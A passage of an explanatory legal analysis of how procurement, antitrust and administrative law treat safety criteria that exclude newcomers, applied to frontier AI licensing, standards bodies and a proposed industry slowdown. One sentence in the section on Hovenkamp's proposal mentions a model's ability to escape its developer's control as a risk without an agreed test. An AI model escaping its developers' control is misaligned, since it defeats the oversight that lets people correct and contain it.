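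By then Oracle said it had obtained the FedRAMP authorisation and asked for another chance to bid. The appeals court refused, because the question was whether the requirements were lawful when Oracle protested. The Pentagon had meanwhile chosen Microsoft, and AWS had sued over that decision. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, and the following year it gave a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon could evidently work with several suppliers, although this does not prove it was wrong to require the authorisation in 2018.

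### How often protests succeed

In fiscal year 2024 GAO decided 386 protests on their merits and sustained 61, or 16 per cent. From 2020 to 2024 the share was between 13 and 16 per cent in every year except 2023, when it rose to 31 per cent, largely because of many successful protests over a single purchase of information technology services.

These figures leave out cases in which the agency makes a change before a decision, as the Navy did when it cut the requirement SPARC had protested from ten employees to five. With those cases included, about half of all protests lead to some change. But the change may be small, and the company may still lose the contract. SPARC also objected to the five-employee requirement.

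GAO does not publish a separate success rate for protests against restrictive requirements. Most of its decisions concern how an agency judged the bids it received. Its protest figures also omit companies that saw they could not meet the requirements and did not protest, perhaps to avoid a dispute with a future customer.

### Equivalent products and size limits in European law

European Union law relies more on fixed rules and less on the buyer's explanation. Under the main procurement directive, from 2014, a public authority can describe what it wants by performance, for example a pipe that carries a certain flow without leaking. It can also refer to a technical standard, but must add the words "or equivalent". The directive generally forbids an authority to name a brand, patent, origin or production process in a way that favours some companies. If the authority cannot describe the product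 precisely in any other way, it may name one, again with "or equivalent". A bidder can then use any appropriate evidence to prove that its own product is equivalent.

The Court of Justice applied these rules strictly in January 2025, in *DYKA Plastics v Fluvius System Operator*. Fluvius, which runs sewers in Flanders, required stoneware pipes for waste water and concrete pipes for rainwater. DYKA makes plastic pipes, so it could not compete. It sued in a Belgian court, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the directive. The Court ruled that an authority may not specify a material without adding "or equivalent" unless the subject of the contract makes that material unavoidable. A material could be unavoidable if the new work has to match its surroundings, or if no other solution would work technically. An authority that excludes companies by breaking these rules also necessarily breaches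 its duty to give bidders equal access.

An American agency that accepts only one solution can defend that choice with a reasonable explanation, as ICE did when it accepted only CMMI certificates. A European authority that specifies a material usually has to let makers of other materials try to prove that theirs are as good, though they have to provide the proof themselves. American agencies that specify a product by name use a similar formula, "brand name or equal", and have to list the features that an equal product must have.

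The directive also limits the yearly turnover an authority may require of bidders, normally to twice the estimated value of the contract. For a €10 million contract the limit is €20 million, so a requirement of €500 million would be 25 times the limit. An authority can exceed the limit if it gives its main reasons, such as special risks in the work. A company with a good reason for lacking the usual financial documents may offer other suitable evidence that it is financially sound.

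Authorities may ask for experience, but the requirement must be related and proportionate to the contract. They normally look at the past three years for goods and services and the past five for construction. A young company can rely on another company's experience if that company will carry out the part of the work that needs it. If the authority wants a quality certificate, it must accept equivalent certificates from other EU countries. It must also accept other evidence from a bidder that could not get a certificate in time through no fault of its own, provided the bidder proves that its methods meet the standard. These rules do not require an authority to hire a company when neither it nor a partner has relevant experience.

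### From buying to regulating

Procurement law applies directly when a government buys AI. A federal agency that accepted bids only from developers with revenue above $500 million would have to show why it could not use a smaller developer, and a European authority would have to compare that threshold with the contract's value. Neither rule binds a legislature that puts the same condition in a licensing law.

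Exclusion by a regulator harms a company more than exclusion by a single buyer, because the company loses all its customers instead of one. When the Forest Service would not consider the 747, Global SuperTanker could still fly it for other governments, and the aircraft had recently worked in Chile and Israel. If aviation regulators had refused to let the aircraft fly, it would have had no customers anywhere. A legislature that excludes companies from a whole market should have at least as good an explanation as a buyer of fire retardant or call-centre services.

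A buyer with one contract to award has to choose between bidders, so it can reasonably prefer the one with more experience. A regulator usually doesn't have to choose. If its safety standard is 95 out of 100, an incumbent that scores 99 and an entrant that scores 97 can both sell. The reasoning that favoured the Navy's incumbents therefore has little relevance to licensing, except where safety requires a limit on how many companies may hold a dangerous model.

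Deadlines also work differently for licences. The Pentagon had to compare proposals as they stood on one day, and Oracle could compete for the replacement contract a few years later. A licensing office can accept applications at any time, so a company that obtains its security certificate in March can apply then without waiting for another competition. The rule that a company must object before bids close would also work badly for a licence, because a start-up founded in 2029 cannot object in 2026 to a criterion that will exclude it.

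Regulators can use some of procurement law's methods with little change. They can write down the reason for a criterion when they adopt it, as the Navy did for SPARC and the Forest Service did not for its tank limit, and check whether the clause matches that reason. A licence that counted only models a company had released under its own name would repeat the Army's mistake at Fort McCoy by ignoring a company's record of running the same kind of model safely for somebody else. Regulators can also ask, as GAO did of ICE, whether they need a certificate when a developer applies or only when the public begins to use the model.

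AI regulators have a stronger case than most buyers for erring on the side of caution, because an AI accident could be very large, whereas an agency that hires a poor call centre can hire another. If judges defer to experts on firefighting, they have reason to defer to them on weapons and cyberattacks too. But the experts must have studied the question, and the Forest Service's experts had not.

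## Antitrust law on private safety standards

Procurement law deals with officials who write a requirement to suit one supplier, but many safety criteria come from suppliers, who agree in committee on standards for their whole industry. In the United States, the main limit on these committees is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that proves a violation can recover three times its losses.

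### Why competitors write standards together

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp writes that the United States has about 600 private standard-setting organisations. These organisations rely on companies in the industry because those companies know how the products fail. Their work can help newcomers, since a buyer who has never heard of a small manufacturer may still trust a product that carries a respected laboratory's label.

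The companies that know most about a product also gain when a rival's version fails a safety standard. The Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in a 1980s dispute over electrical conduit, accepted that private standards can promote competition but warned, quoting the Supreme Court, that the organisations behind them "can be rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity".

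A private standard can keep a product off the market even where the law doesn't require compliance. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Many states and cities adopt the code into law. Where they don't, testing laboratories still normally refuse to label products that don't meet the code, many insurers refuse to cover buildings that contain them, and many electricians refuse to install them.

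### From near-automatic condemnation to the rule of reason

Under the per se rule, American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking what harm they did. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

In the early 1960s, safety standards came close to falling under the per se rule. Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners sued, alleging that its competitors influenced the tests and that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the suit because the company had not shown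 any wider harm to the public. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court revived it, holding that harm to one small manufacturer was enough for the suit to proceed.

The Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule in 1985, in a case about a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supplies shop. It reserved automatic condemnation mainly for powerful firms that cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete. A federal appeals court had already upheld a judgment against trade associations over their certification of boat trailers. It reconsidered after the 1985 decision and reversed itself in *Moore v. Boating Industry Associations* because it found no evidence that the associations intended to harm competition.

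Hovenkamp explains that a company challenging a genuine standard today must prove that the standard-setters have market power and that the standard limits competition on price or quality. Radiant Burners might still win, because customers who can't get gas can't use its burners. A company has a much weaker case if customers can use its product without the seal.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel, which the National Electrical Code allowed. The company Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and asked the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, to approve it. A professional panel agreed, but the association's members still had to vote on the proposal at their annual meeting.

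Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to defeat the proposal on plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. Allied Tube alone signed up 155, including the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have won by about 390 to 164.

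Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking any. A jury found that they had nevertheless subverted the process, and put Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million, which was tripled to $11.4 million. The jury also found that Allied Tube had sincerely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. The concern had a scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a tall building.

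Allied Tube argued that it was really lobbying the states and cities that would copy the code. Under a rule called Noerr-Pennington immunity, genuine petitioning of government generally does not violate American antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The association was not a legislature, even though legislatures copied its work, and some of the people who voted had a financial interest in the result. A company that helps decide a private standard in those circumstances cannot claim the immunity for harm the standard causes in the market independently of any law that adopts it. The justices did not review whether Allied Tube had broken antitrust law, but without its defence the jury's verdict stood.

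The justices also held that following an association's rules is no defence when those rules fail to keep self-interested members from biasing the outcome. Under the ruling, Allied Tube could still have sent engineers to the meeting to explain the danger of fumes. But its recruits gave no reasons for their votes, and few had the technical papers needed to follow the debate.

Indian Head recovered damages only for the standard's own effect on buyers, not for sales it lost because a state or city had copied the code into law. If lawmakers wrote an AI industry standard into a licensing statute, the statute would cause most of the exclusion, so this case would help a start-up less.

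### A misleading answer about boilers

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for these devices, and a small company, Hydrolevel, was starting to win customers with one that had a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code, which at least 45 states had adopted.

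A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME committee that interpreted the code. He and his colleagues worked with the committee's chairman on a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the reply that ASME sent as its own. The reply suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

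Hydrolevel sued ASME, which replied that it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable anyway, because the committee members had acted with its apparent authority. Customers had no way to tell an official reading of the code from one that a competitor had arranged. The decision gave standard-setting organisations a strong reason to watch their volunteers.

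The AI industry will produce many questions about how to interpret its safety standards, because they will contain phrases such as "adequate monitoring" that engineers can't measure with an instrument. If a start-up monitors its model in an unusual way, its customers may ask the standards body whether the method complies. An unfair answer could harm the start-up as much as an unfair standard, and it would attract less attention because no committee has to vote on it.

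### When a body refuses to certify

A company that fails to get a certificate cannot win an antitrust suit just by proving that it deserved the certificate. Eliason, a Michigan maker of walk-in coolers and freezers, sued the National Sanitation Foundation, several competitors and a group of health officials in 1971. The foundation's standards guided both manufacturers and health officials. The Sixth Circuit rejected Eliason's appeal in *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980). According to Hovenkamp, who considers this the leading case, Eliason had to show either that the foundation had discriminated against it compared with its competitors, or that the programme as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

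The Fifth Circuit's *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) goes further. The American Petroleum Institute was the only American body that set standards for oilfield equipment, and it licensed its monogram for use on products that met them. Consolidated made sucker rods, the long steel rods that work a pump at the bottom of an oil well. Other companies forged each rod from one piece of steel, but Consolidated threaded the ends on separately, which was cheaper. The institute's specification had hardly changed since 1927 and did not mention threaded ends.

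Consolidated applied for the monogram in June 1981. A committee of buyers doubted the rods' strength, and institute staff wanted more time to study them. In September, after Consolidated threatened to sue, the institute set up a group to consider changing the specification. The institute approved the rods in April 1983, 22 months after the application, and Consolidated sued a week later.

The judges ruled for the institute even though they assumed that the delay might have been unjustified. Oil companies could buy rods without the monogram, and Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of them in 1981. The company could also have reassured buyers with warranties, free samples or tests by another laboratory. The committee that doubted the rods consisted of customers, who had no reason to want fewer suppliers. The institute had also approved another company's unconventional rod at about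 the same time. If every rejected applicant could sue, the judges wrote, federal courts would become "boards of automatic review" for standards committees.

That reasoning depends on buyers being free to ignore the certificate. If a law forbids the release of a model without one, a start-up cannot offer its customers a warranty and a free trial instead. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the Hydrolevel case partly on this ground, because the boiler code had the force of law. Its decision also offers little reassurance to a company that fears delay. Consolidated could wait 22 months because an oil rod designed in 1981 was still worth buying in 1983, but few customers want a 22-month-old AI model.

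### The table-saw case

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a device that stops a table saw's blade when it touches a person, so the user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. His company, SawStop, offered to license it to the big saw makers for about 8 per cent of the wholesale price. Several were interested, but by June 2002 all negotiations had failed. SawStop then asked the testing company UL, whose table saw standards the industry widely accepted, to require the technology on every saw. A UL panel that included several saw makers rejected the proposal in February 2003.

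SawStop started making its own saws and sued the manufacturers in 2014. It claimed that they had agreed at a trade association's annual meeting in October 2001 that none of them would take a licence. If one adopted the device, customers who had lost fingers on the others' saws could argue in court that those saws were needlessly dangerous. SawStop also claimed that the manufacturers had conspired to defeat its proposal at UL and had then corrupted UL's rules on blade guards.

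The complaint about blade guards concerned a design standard, which prescribes how a thing is made. UL's rule required a modular guard with one barrier on top and two at the sides, and ruled out a hood. A performance standard, which prescribes the result a thing must achieve, might have specified how well a guard must keep fingers away from the blade. SawStop thought the rule was ineffective and suspected that the manufacturers wanted it in order to impose costs on SawStop.

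In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (2014), named after SawStop's parent company, the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed all the claims. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against some of the manufacturers but upheld the dismissal of both claims about UL's standards. SawStop had described the alleged boycott in detail, including the meeting, who attended, their motive and a majority vote. About UL, it alleged little more than that the manufacturers sat on the panel and voted the same way, which the court considered "ordinary participation in lawful standard-setting processes".

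The judges also doubted that UL had excluded anyone. SawStop could sell its saws and, as far as they could tell, put the UL label on them. It was objecting to UL's refusal to make everyone else buy SawStop's technology. The judges didn't consider the blade-guard requirements exclusionary either, because any extra cost fell on every company that made saws to UL's standard. That reasoning is economically weak, because a new design costs a company that sells 1,000 saws far more per saw than one that sells a million.

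In June 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the manufacturers' appeal, and the boycott claim went back to the trial court. It never reached a jury, and no court decided whether the boycott had happened, because SawStop had sued too late. A company has four years to bring an antitrust suit. SawStop argued that it had learned of the boycott only in 2010, when a retired engineer testified in another trial about the 2001 meeting. The Fourth Circuit found in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) that SawStop had known enough by 2003 for the four years to begin. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that the saw makers were colluding, and in 2006 a law firm had warned him that he might be running out of time.

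The case also shows that a newcomer can want a requirement its rivals can't meet. SawStop held patents on the technology it asked UL to require, so every saw maker would have needed a licence or a way round the patents. A standard that set a maximum depth of cut would have protected fingers just as well, and manufacturers could have tried to meet it with their own inventions.

### Procedure and technical judgement

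Under these decisions, a company that challenges a private standard normally has to show that its competitors used improper means, such as a packed vote, a false statement or a bribe, and that the standard kept it out of the market. Showing that the standard is mistaken is not enough by itself, and judges rarely ask whether the committee was right on technical questions such as toxic fumes or the strength of a threaded joint.

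A standards body does not violate antitrust law merely by having a poor procedure. In its 1985 decision the Supreme Court said that the antitrust laws do not require joint ventures to give anyone due process, and the Fifth Circuit relied on this to reject Consolidated's complaint that it had no right of appeal inside the institute. But competitors who exploit a poor procedure cannot defend themselves by saying that they followed it.

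Antitrust judges have good reasons to stay out of the technical argument, since they are not engineers and a committee that risked triple damages for each mistake might stop writing standards. Procurement law is more demanding because an agency has to give a sensible reason for its requirement. The Forest Service lost the case about firefighting aircraft because none of its evidence supported its limit on tank size. If a private association of aircraft operators had adopted the same limit after an honest vote, an antitrust court would probably not have looked at the evidence.

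Antitrust law protects an entrant from a rigged standards committee, but not from one whose members mostly work for incumbents and share their view of the problem. For example, five of the nine people writing a monitoring standard might work for large developers and sincerely conclude that every developer must be able to read suspicious conversations. That rule would shut out a start-up that lets hospitals run its model on their own machines. Even if its own safeguards worked just as well, the start-up would probably lose an antitrust suit because nobody packed the committee or lied to it.

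### The European conditions

European law tells standards bodies more directly how to behave. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain that a standard will normally fall outside the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- Any competitor in the affected markets can take part in writing it.
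- The procedure is transparent, so that outsiders can follow the work and learn in good time what is coming.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Companies that want to use it have access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that does not meet one of these conditions is not automatically illegal. The Commission then looks at its likely effects, including the market shares of the companies behind it and whether rival standards exist. The guidelines also allow a small group to do the early work for a limited time if it needs to move quickly, as long as competitors can take part at the major stages.

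The steel companies could pack the meeting because the association let almost anyone join and vote, so open participation would not have protected Indian Head. The guidelines partly deal with this by expecting standards bodies to allocate votes by objective and non-discriminatory rules. On access, a company with essential patents normally has to promise to license them on fair terms. Under SawStop's proposal, saw makers might have disputed whether 8 per cent was fair.

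The conditions don't guarantee an unusual product access to the market. EMC Development, a Swedish company with a new kind of cement, complained to the Commission that established producers had used the European cement standard to keep it out of the market. The Commission rejected the complaint, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2010. As in the American cases, the complaint was hard to win because the standard was formally voluntary and the procedure for writing it was open.

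### European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The standards cover areas such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity for high-risk systems like recruitment software. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a finished standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

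The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must produce its own evidence that its product satisfies the Act, and customers may be less willing to read that evidence than to accept a familiar standard number. For some biometric systems, a developer can assess its own product only if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise it must pay an outside certifier. The standards formally meet the condition that nobody must comply, but a small company may not be able to afford the alternative.

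Participation in standards-setting is also formally open, but experts normally join through their country's standards body, and the work takes years of meetings. A company with 5,000 employees can send a specialist to all of them, while a start-up with 12 employees would have to give up a large part of its engineering team. The EU helps by funding a few organisations to represent small businesses, consumers and workers, but a representative of all small businesses may not understand one company's unusual design.

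The EU has made it harder for a company to take over a vote on a standard. Since a 2022 amendment to its standardisation law, only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. A company that wanted to copy Allied Tube would have to win over several national delegations instead of packing one meeting with its own voters. Public access to standards has also improved. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered the release of four standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and the public has an interest in reading them.

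Developers of frontier models mostly use the EU Code of Practice for now because no European standard covers their duties yet. If the Commission asks for one, the companies with the most experience testing frontier models will have the most to offer the committee drafting it, and they will already have products on the market.

### Industry bodies for frontier AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and its members share information about threats. At its launch, it offered membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. A start-up that has not yet released such a model would not qualify, however committed it is to safety.

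The membership rule does little harm as long as the Forum only publishes advice, because anyone can read the advice or ignore it. The rule would matter more if an insurer or a legislature made the advice a requirement, since future competitors would have had no say in it. A body that expected its work to become mandatory could let entrants and users vote on it.

A joint refusal to deal would be more serious. Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent computing power to other AI companies. If they agreed to stop renting chips to any developer that lacked the Forum's approval, the arrangement would look very like the one Radiant Burners complained of, because a frontier developer without its own data centres needs rented chips much as a burner needs gas. A provider acting alone could usually lawfully refuse to rent to a customer it thought dangerous.

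### The proposals for a shared slowdown

In 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development of the most capable models. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival. Slowing down together would reduce that risk, but an agreement between competitors to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, is close to what the Sherman Act was written to prevent.

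In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client before the client chose an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The justices refused to consider whether this was true, because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

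Competitors have also been accused of agreeing to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Carmakers had an interest in delaying equipment that cost money and did not help sell cars. The alleged boycott of SawStop would also have delayed a safety device. An AI slowdown is aimed at dangerous abilities, but an agreement on release timing could also delay better safeguards.

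Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. The argument for a waiver is that the rule of reason may well permit a given agreement, but a company finds out only after years of litigation and pays triple damages if it guessed wrong. Cautious lawyers may therefore block talks that a court would have allowed.

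AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase meant that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and set out another way to organise safety talks.

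The companies could profit from a slowdown even if their safety concerns were sincere. Suppose four developers each release two flagship models a year, and each model costs $1 billion to train. If only one developer cuts back to a single release, it saves $1 billion but loses customers to the other three. If all four cut back, each saves $1 billion and keeps its customers.

If four developers agree to slow down and the agreement covers only them, a fifth can catch up while they wait, and their advantage shrinks. The public is then no safer, because the fifth developer soon has the same dangerous abilities. To improve safety for long, the four need some way to hold back companies that never signed, for example by persuading chip suppliers not to serve them. A slowdown that improves safety is therefore more likely to entrench the companies that designed it, which is a good reason to leave the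 power over outsiders to a government.

### Hovenkamp's alternative

Hovenkamp is also suspicious of a private agreement to restrain innovation, because he thinks competitors seeking the highest profit would choose a much slower pace than is best for the public. He doubts that legislation alone would be enough, since too many interest groups shape it and it adapts slowly. He is not persuaded by Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks existing law can handle dangerous AI products. He argues that such enforcement comes after the harm, and that if it were enough, industries would hardly need so many bodies that set standards in advance.

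He proposes a properly constructed standard-setting organisation for AI, possibly with government as well as private members. Members could agree not to release or use any product the organisation identified as unsafe. The organisation could not bind outsiders unless a government gave it that power, but insurers often belong to such organisations and sometimes refuse to cover products that fail the standard. Courts would judge the organisation under the rule of reason, with considerable deference to its experts, provided that nobody manipulated the process as the steel makers and McDonnell & Miller did.

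Such a standard differs from a slowdown because a company can release its model sooner by making it safer. Suppose the members agree that nobody will release a model until an outside evaluator finds that it gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. A company with better safeguards gets to market first, so the members still compete, partly on safety. If they instead agree that nobody will release more than one flagship model a year, better safeguards don't help a company release sooner. A court would probably accept the weapons rule as a safety standard and treat the yearly limit as a restriction on output.

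The weapons rule works only if the evaluator has a reliable test. Some risks have no agreed test, such as a model's ability to escape its developer's control. For these, the organisation would have to choose between a vague standard, which gives its members more room to favour each other, and a fixed delay, which looks more like a cartel. Hovenkamp calls his thoughts preliminary and allows that a powerful enough threat might lead courts to accept even a naked agreement.

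### What the antitrust experts preferred

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities need special protection. In the anonymous answers, published in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries that set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all. At least one was open to an exemption, worried that coordination without clear limits would be a slippery slope. The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, so the answers are a better guide to which arguments specialists find persuasive than to how many hold each view.

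Several of the experts suggested business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Getting a letter takes less time than passing an act of Congress, and the department can change its mind if the plan turns out to harm competition. But a letter does not stop anyone else from suing, so it would only partly address the companies' fear of litigation.

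The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces the antitrust risk for companies that notify the government of a joint research or production venture. Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff normally recovers its actual losses instead of three times as much. AI companies could use the act to build shared safety tests, though it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay releases. In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to standard-setting organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

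The table-saw makers used the 1993 law in 2003, when they gave notice of a joint venture to develop their own technology for preventing blade injuries. SawStop called the venture a smokescreen and said it produced nothing. But the notice was public, and the judges later counted SawStop's knowledge of it as a reason the company should have sued earlier. A public register of joint ventures can therefore help an entrant by showing what its competitors are planning, if the entrant acts in time.

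### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The suit is pending.

The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who say similar things in public may merely share an opinion, and urging the government to act is generally lawful even when competitors do it together. SawStop's boycott claim survived a motion to dismiss because the company described a specific meeting and vote. The subscribers would need something comparable, such as evidence that the companies agreed on release dates or limits on training. Amodei's request for a waiver could support either side, because it suggests both that the companies wanted to coordinate and that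 they did not think they could lawfully do so yet.

The subscribers will also have to show that the agreement harmed them. If the four companies kept releasing models as fast as before, the subscribers lost nothing. If releases did slow down, the companies could reply that each had its own reasons, such as the time needed for testing or a shortage of chips.

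## When the criterion is in a statute or an agency rule

The steel companies lost their antitrust case over plastic conduit because they had packed a private association's meeting. If they had persuaded a state legislature to ban plastic conduit, they would almost certainly have been immune. An AI company that persuades lawmakers to adopt a licence condition only it can meet would almost certainly be immune too. An excluded firm usually has to challenge the rule itself, because it cannot sue the competitor that asked for it.

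### Immunity for lobbying

In the 1950s, 24 eastern railroads were losing freight to trucks, so they paid for a publicity campaign against truckers that looked like the spontaneous opinion of independent groups. The governor of Pennsylvania then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc*. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in 1961. The justices reasoned that a government needs to hear what people want from it, and people often want laws because they expect to profit from them. The railroads' wish to hurt the truckers therefore did not make their campaign illegal under the Act.

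Four years later the justices applied the same reasoning to requests made to officials. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and several large producers had tried to drive it out of business, in part by urging the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. A high minimum wage hurts mines that rely on manual labour more than it hurts mechanised ones, so this was an attempt to raise rivals' costs through regulation. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not violate antitrust law even when their purpose is to eliminate competition. The coal company also could not recover damages for what the Secretary had done.

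Suppose an incumbent drafts a $500 million revenue condition, and a leaked email shows that the company chose the figure to keep out two start-ups. The email might embarrass legislators into dropping the condition, but it would not help the start-ups win an antitrust suit.

Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity comes from the antitrust statutes or from the First Amendment right to petition the government. Congress could narrow it only if it comes from the statutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* proposes cutting the immunity back to what the Constitution requires, and notes that the First Amendment has never protected false statements to government agencies. But a narrower immunity could also hurt start-ups that jointly asked Congress for an exemption, because they would need protection from lawsuits too and could less easily afford to defend themselves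 than incumbents could.

### Sham petitions

A company loses its immunity if its petition is a sham, meaning that it uses the government's procedure itself to hurt competitors and doesn't care about the result. In a 1972 case, established trucking companies allegedly opposed their competitors' applications for operating rights whether or not they had any grounds. The Supreme Court let the competitors' suit proceed.

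In 1993 the Supreme Court set a two-part test for sham lawsuits. The lawsuit must be so weak that no reasonable person could expect to win it, and the company must have brought it to harm a competitor through the process itself. Lower courts disagree about whether that test also applies to a series of petitions. According to Carson and Russell (2021), five federal appeals courts use a different test for a series and two do not. Patel (2024) wants the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

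The disagreement could matter to an AI entrant whose competitor files 12 objections to its licence application, each of which takes officials a month to answer. If only one objection was reasonable, a court that judged each filing separately would still protect that one. A court that looked at the whole series could ask whether the competitor had filed them without regard to their merits.

The sham exception is little help against the licence condition itself. A company that lobbies for a condition its rivals can't meet does want the legislature to adopt it, so the petition isn't a sham.

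### State boards run by their own industry

States have a separate immunity. In 1943 the Supreme Court allowed California to run a programme that kept raisin prices up by limiting sales, because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain states acting as governments. A body to which a state delegates its power may also be immune, but if private companies or professionals control it, the state must have clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and must actively supervise what the body does.

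The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners failed the second condition. Six of its eight members were dentists, elected by other dentists. The board sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, which the dentists also sold. The FTC brought an antitrust case, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that market participants could not "regulate their own markets free from antitrust accountability" (Doyle, 2015, *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business*).

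The justices did not fully define active supervision. At a minimum, a state official who does not work in the industry must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to reject or change them.

If a state let a nine-member board approve AI evaluators, and five of the members came from large developers, the board would need this supervision. Without it, an evaluator or start-up that the board shut out could sue. A state could avoid the problem by appointing independent members or by having a state official review each decision. The ruling does not stop a legislature from writing the same exclusion into a statute, and the Sherman Act does not apply to federal agencies.

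### Asking a court to review an agency's reasons

A company can challenge a federal agency's rule more easily than an act of Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A company harmed by the final rule can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The Supreme Court explained this standard in 1983 in a case about car safety. Regulators had cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because most carmakers planned to install belts that passengers could easily detach. The justices rejected this explanation because the regulators had not considered simply requiring airbags. An agency must therefore address an obvious alternative before it decides, and a court will judge the reasons it gave at the time.

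Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to license developers with "adequate resources", and the department proposed requiring revenue of $500 million. A start-up could comment that insurance or a bond would also show that a company can pay for harm. If the department adopted the rule without addressing the suggestion, a court might send it back. The department could then adopt the same figure with a better explanation, so the start-up might only delay the requirement. The start-up's argument would not help if Congress had written the figure into the statute, because the department would not have chosen the figure and would not have to justify it.

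A company can sometimes challenge an old rule because, under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the usual six-year deadline starts when the rule first injures the company. In that case, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI start-up founded in 2035 could use the same argument against a rule from 2027, unless Congress had set a different deadline.

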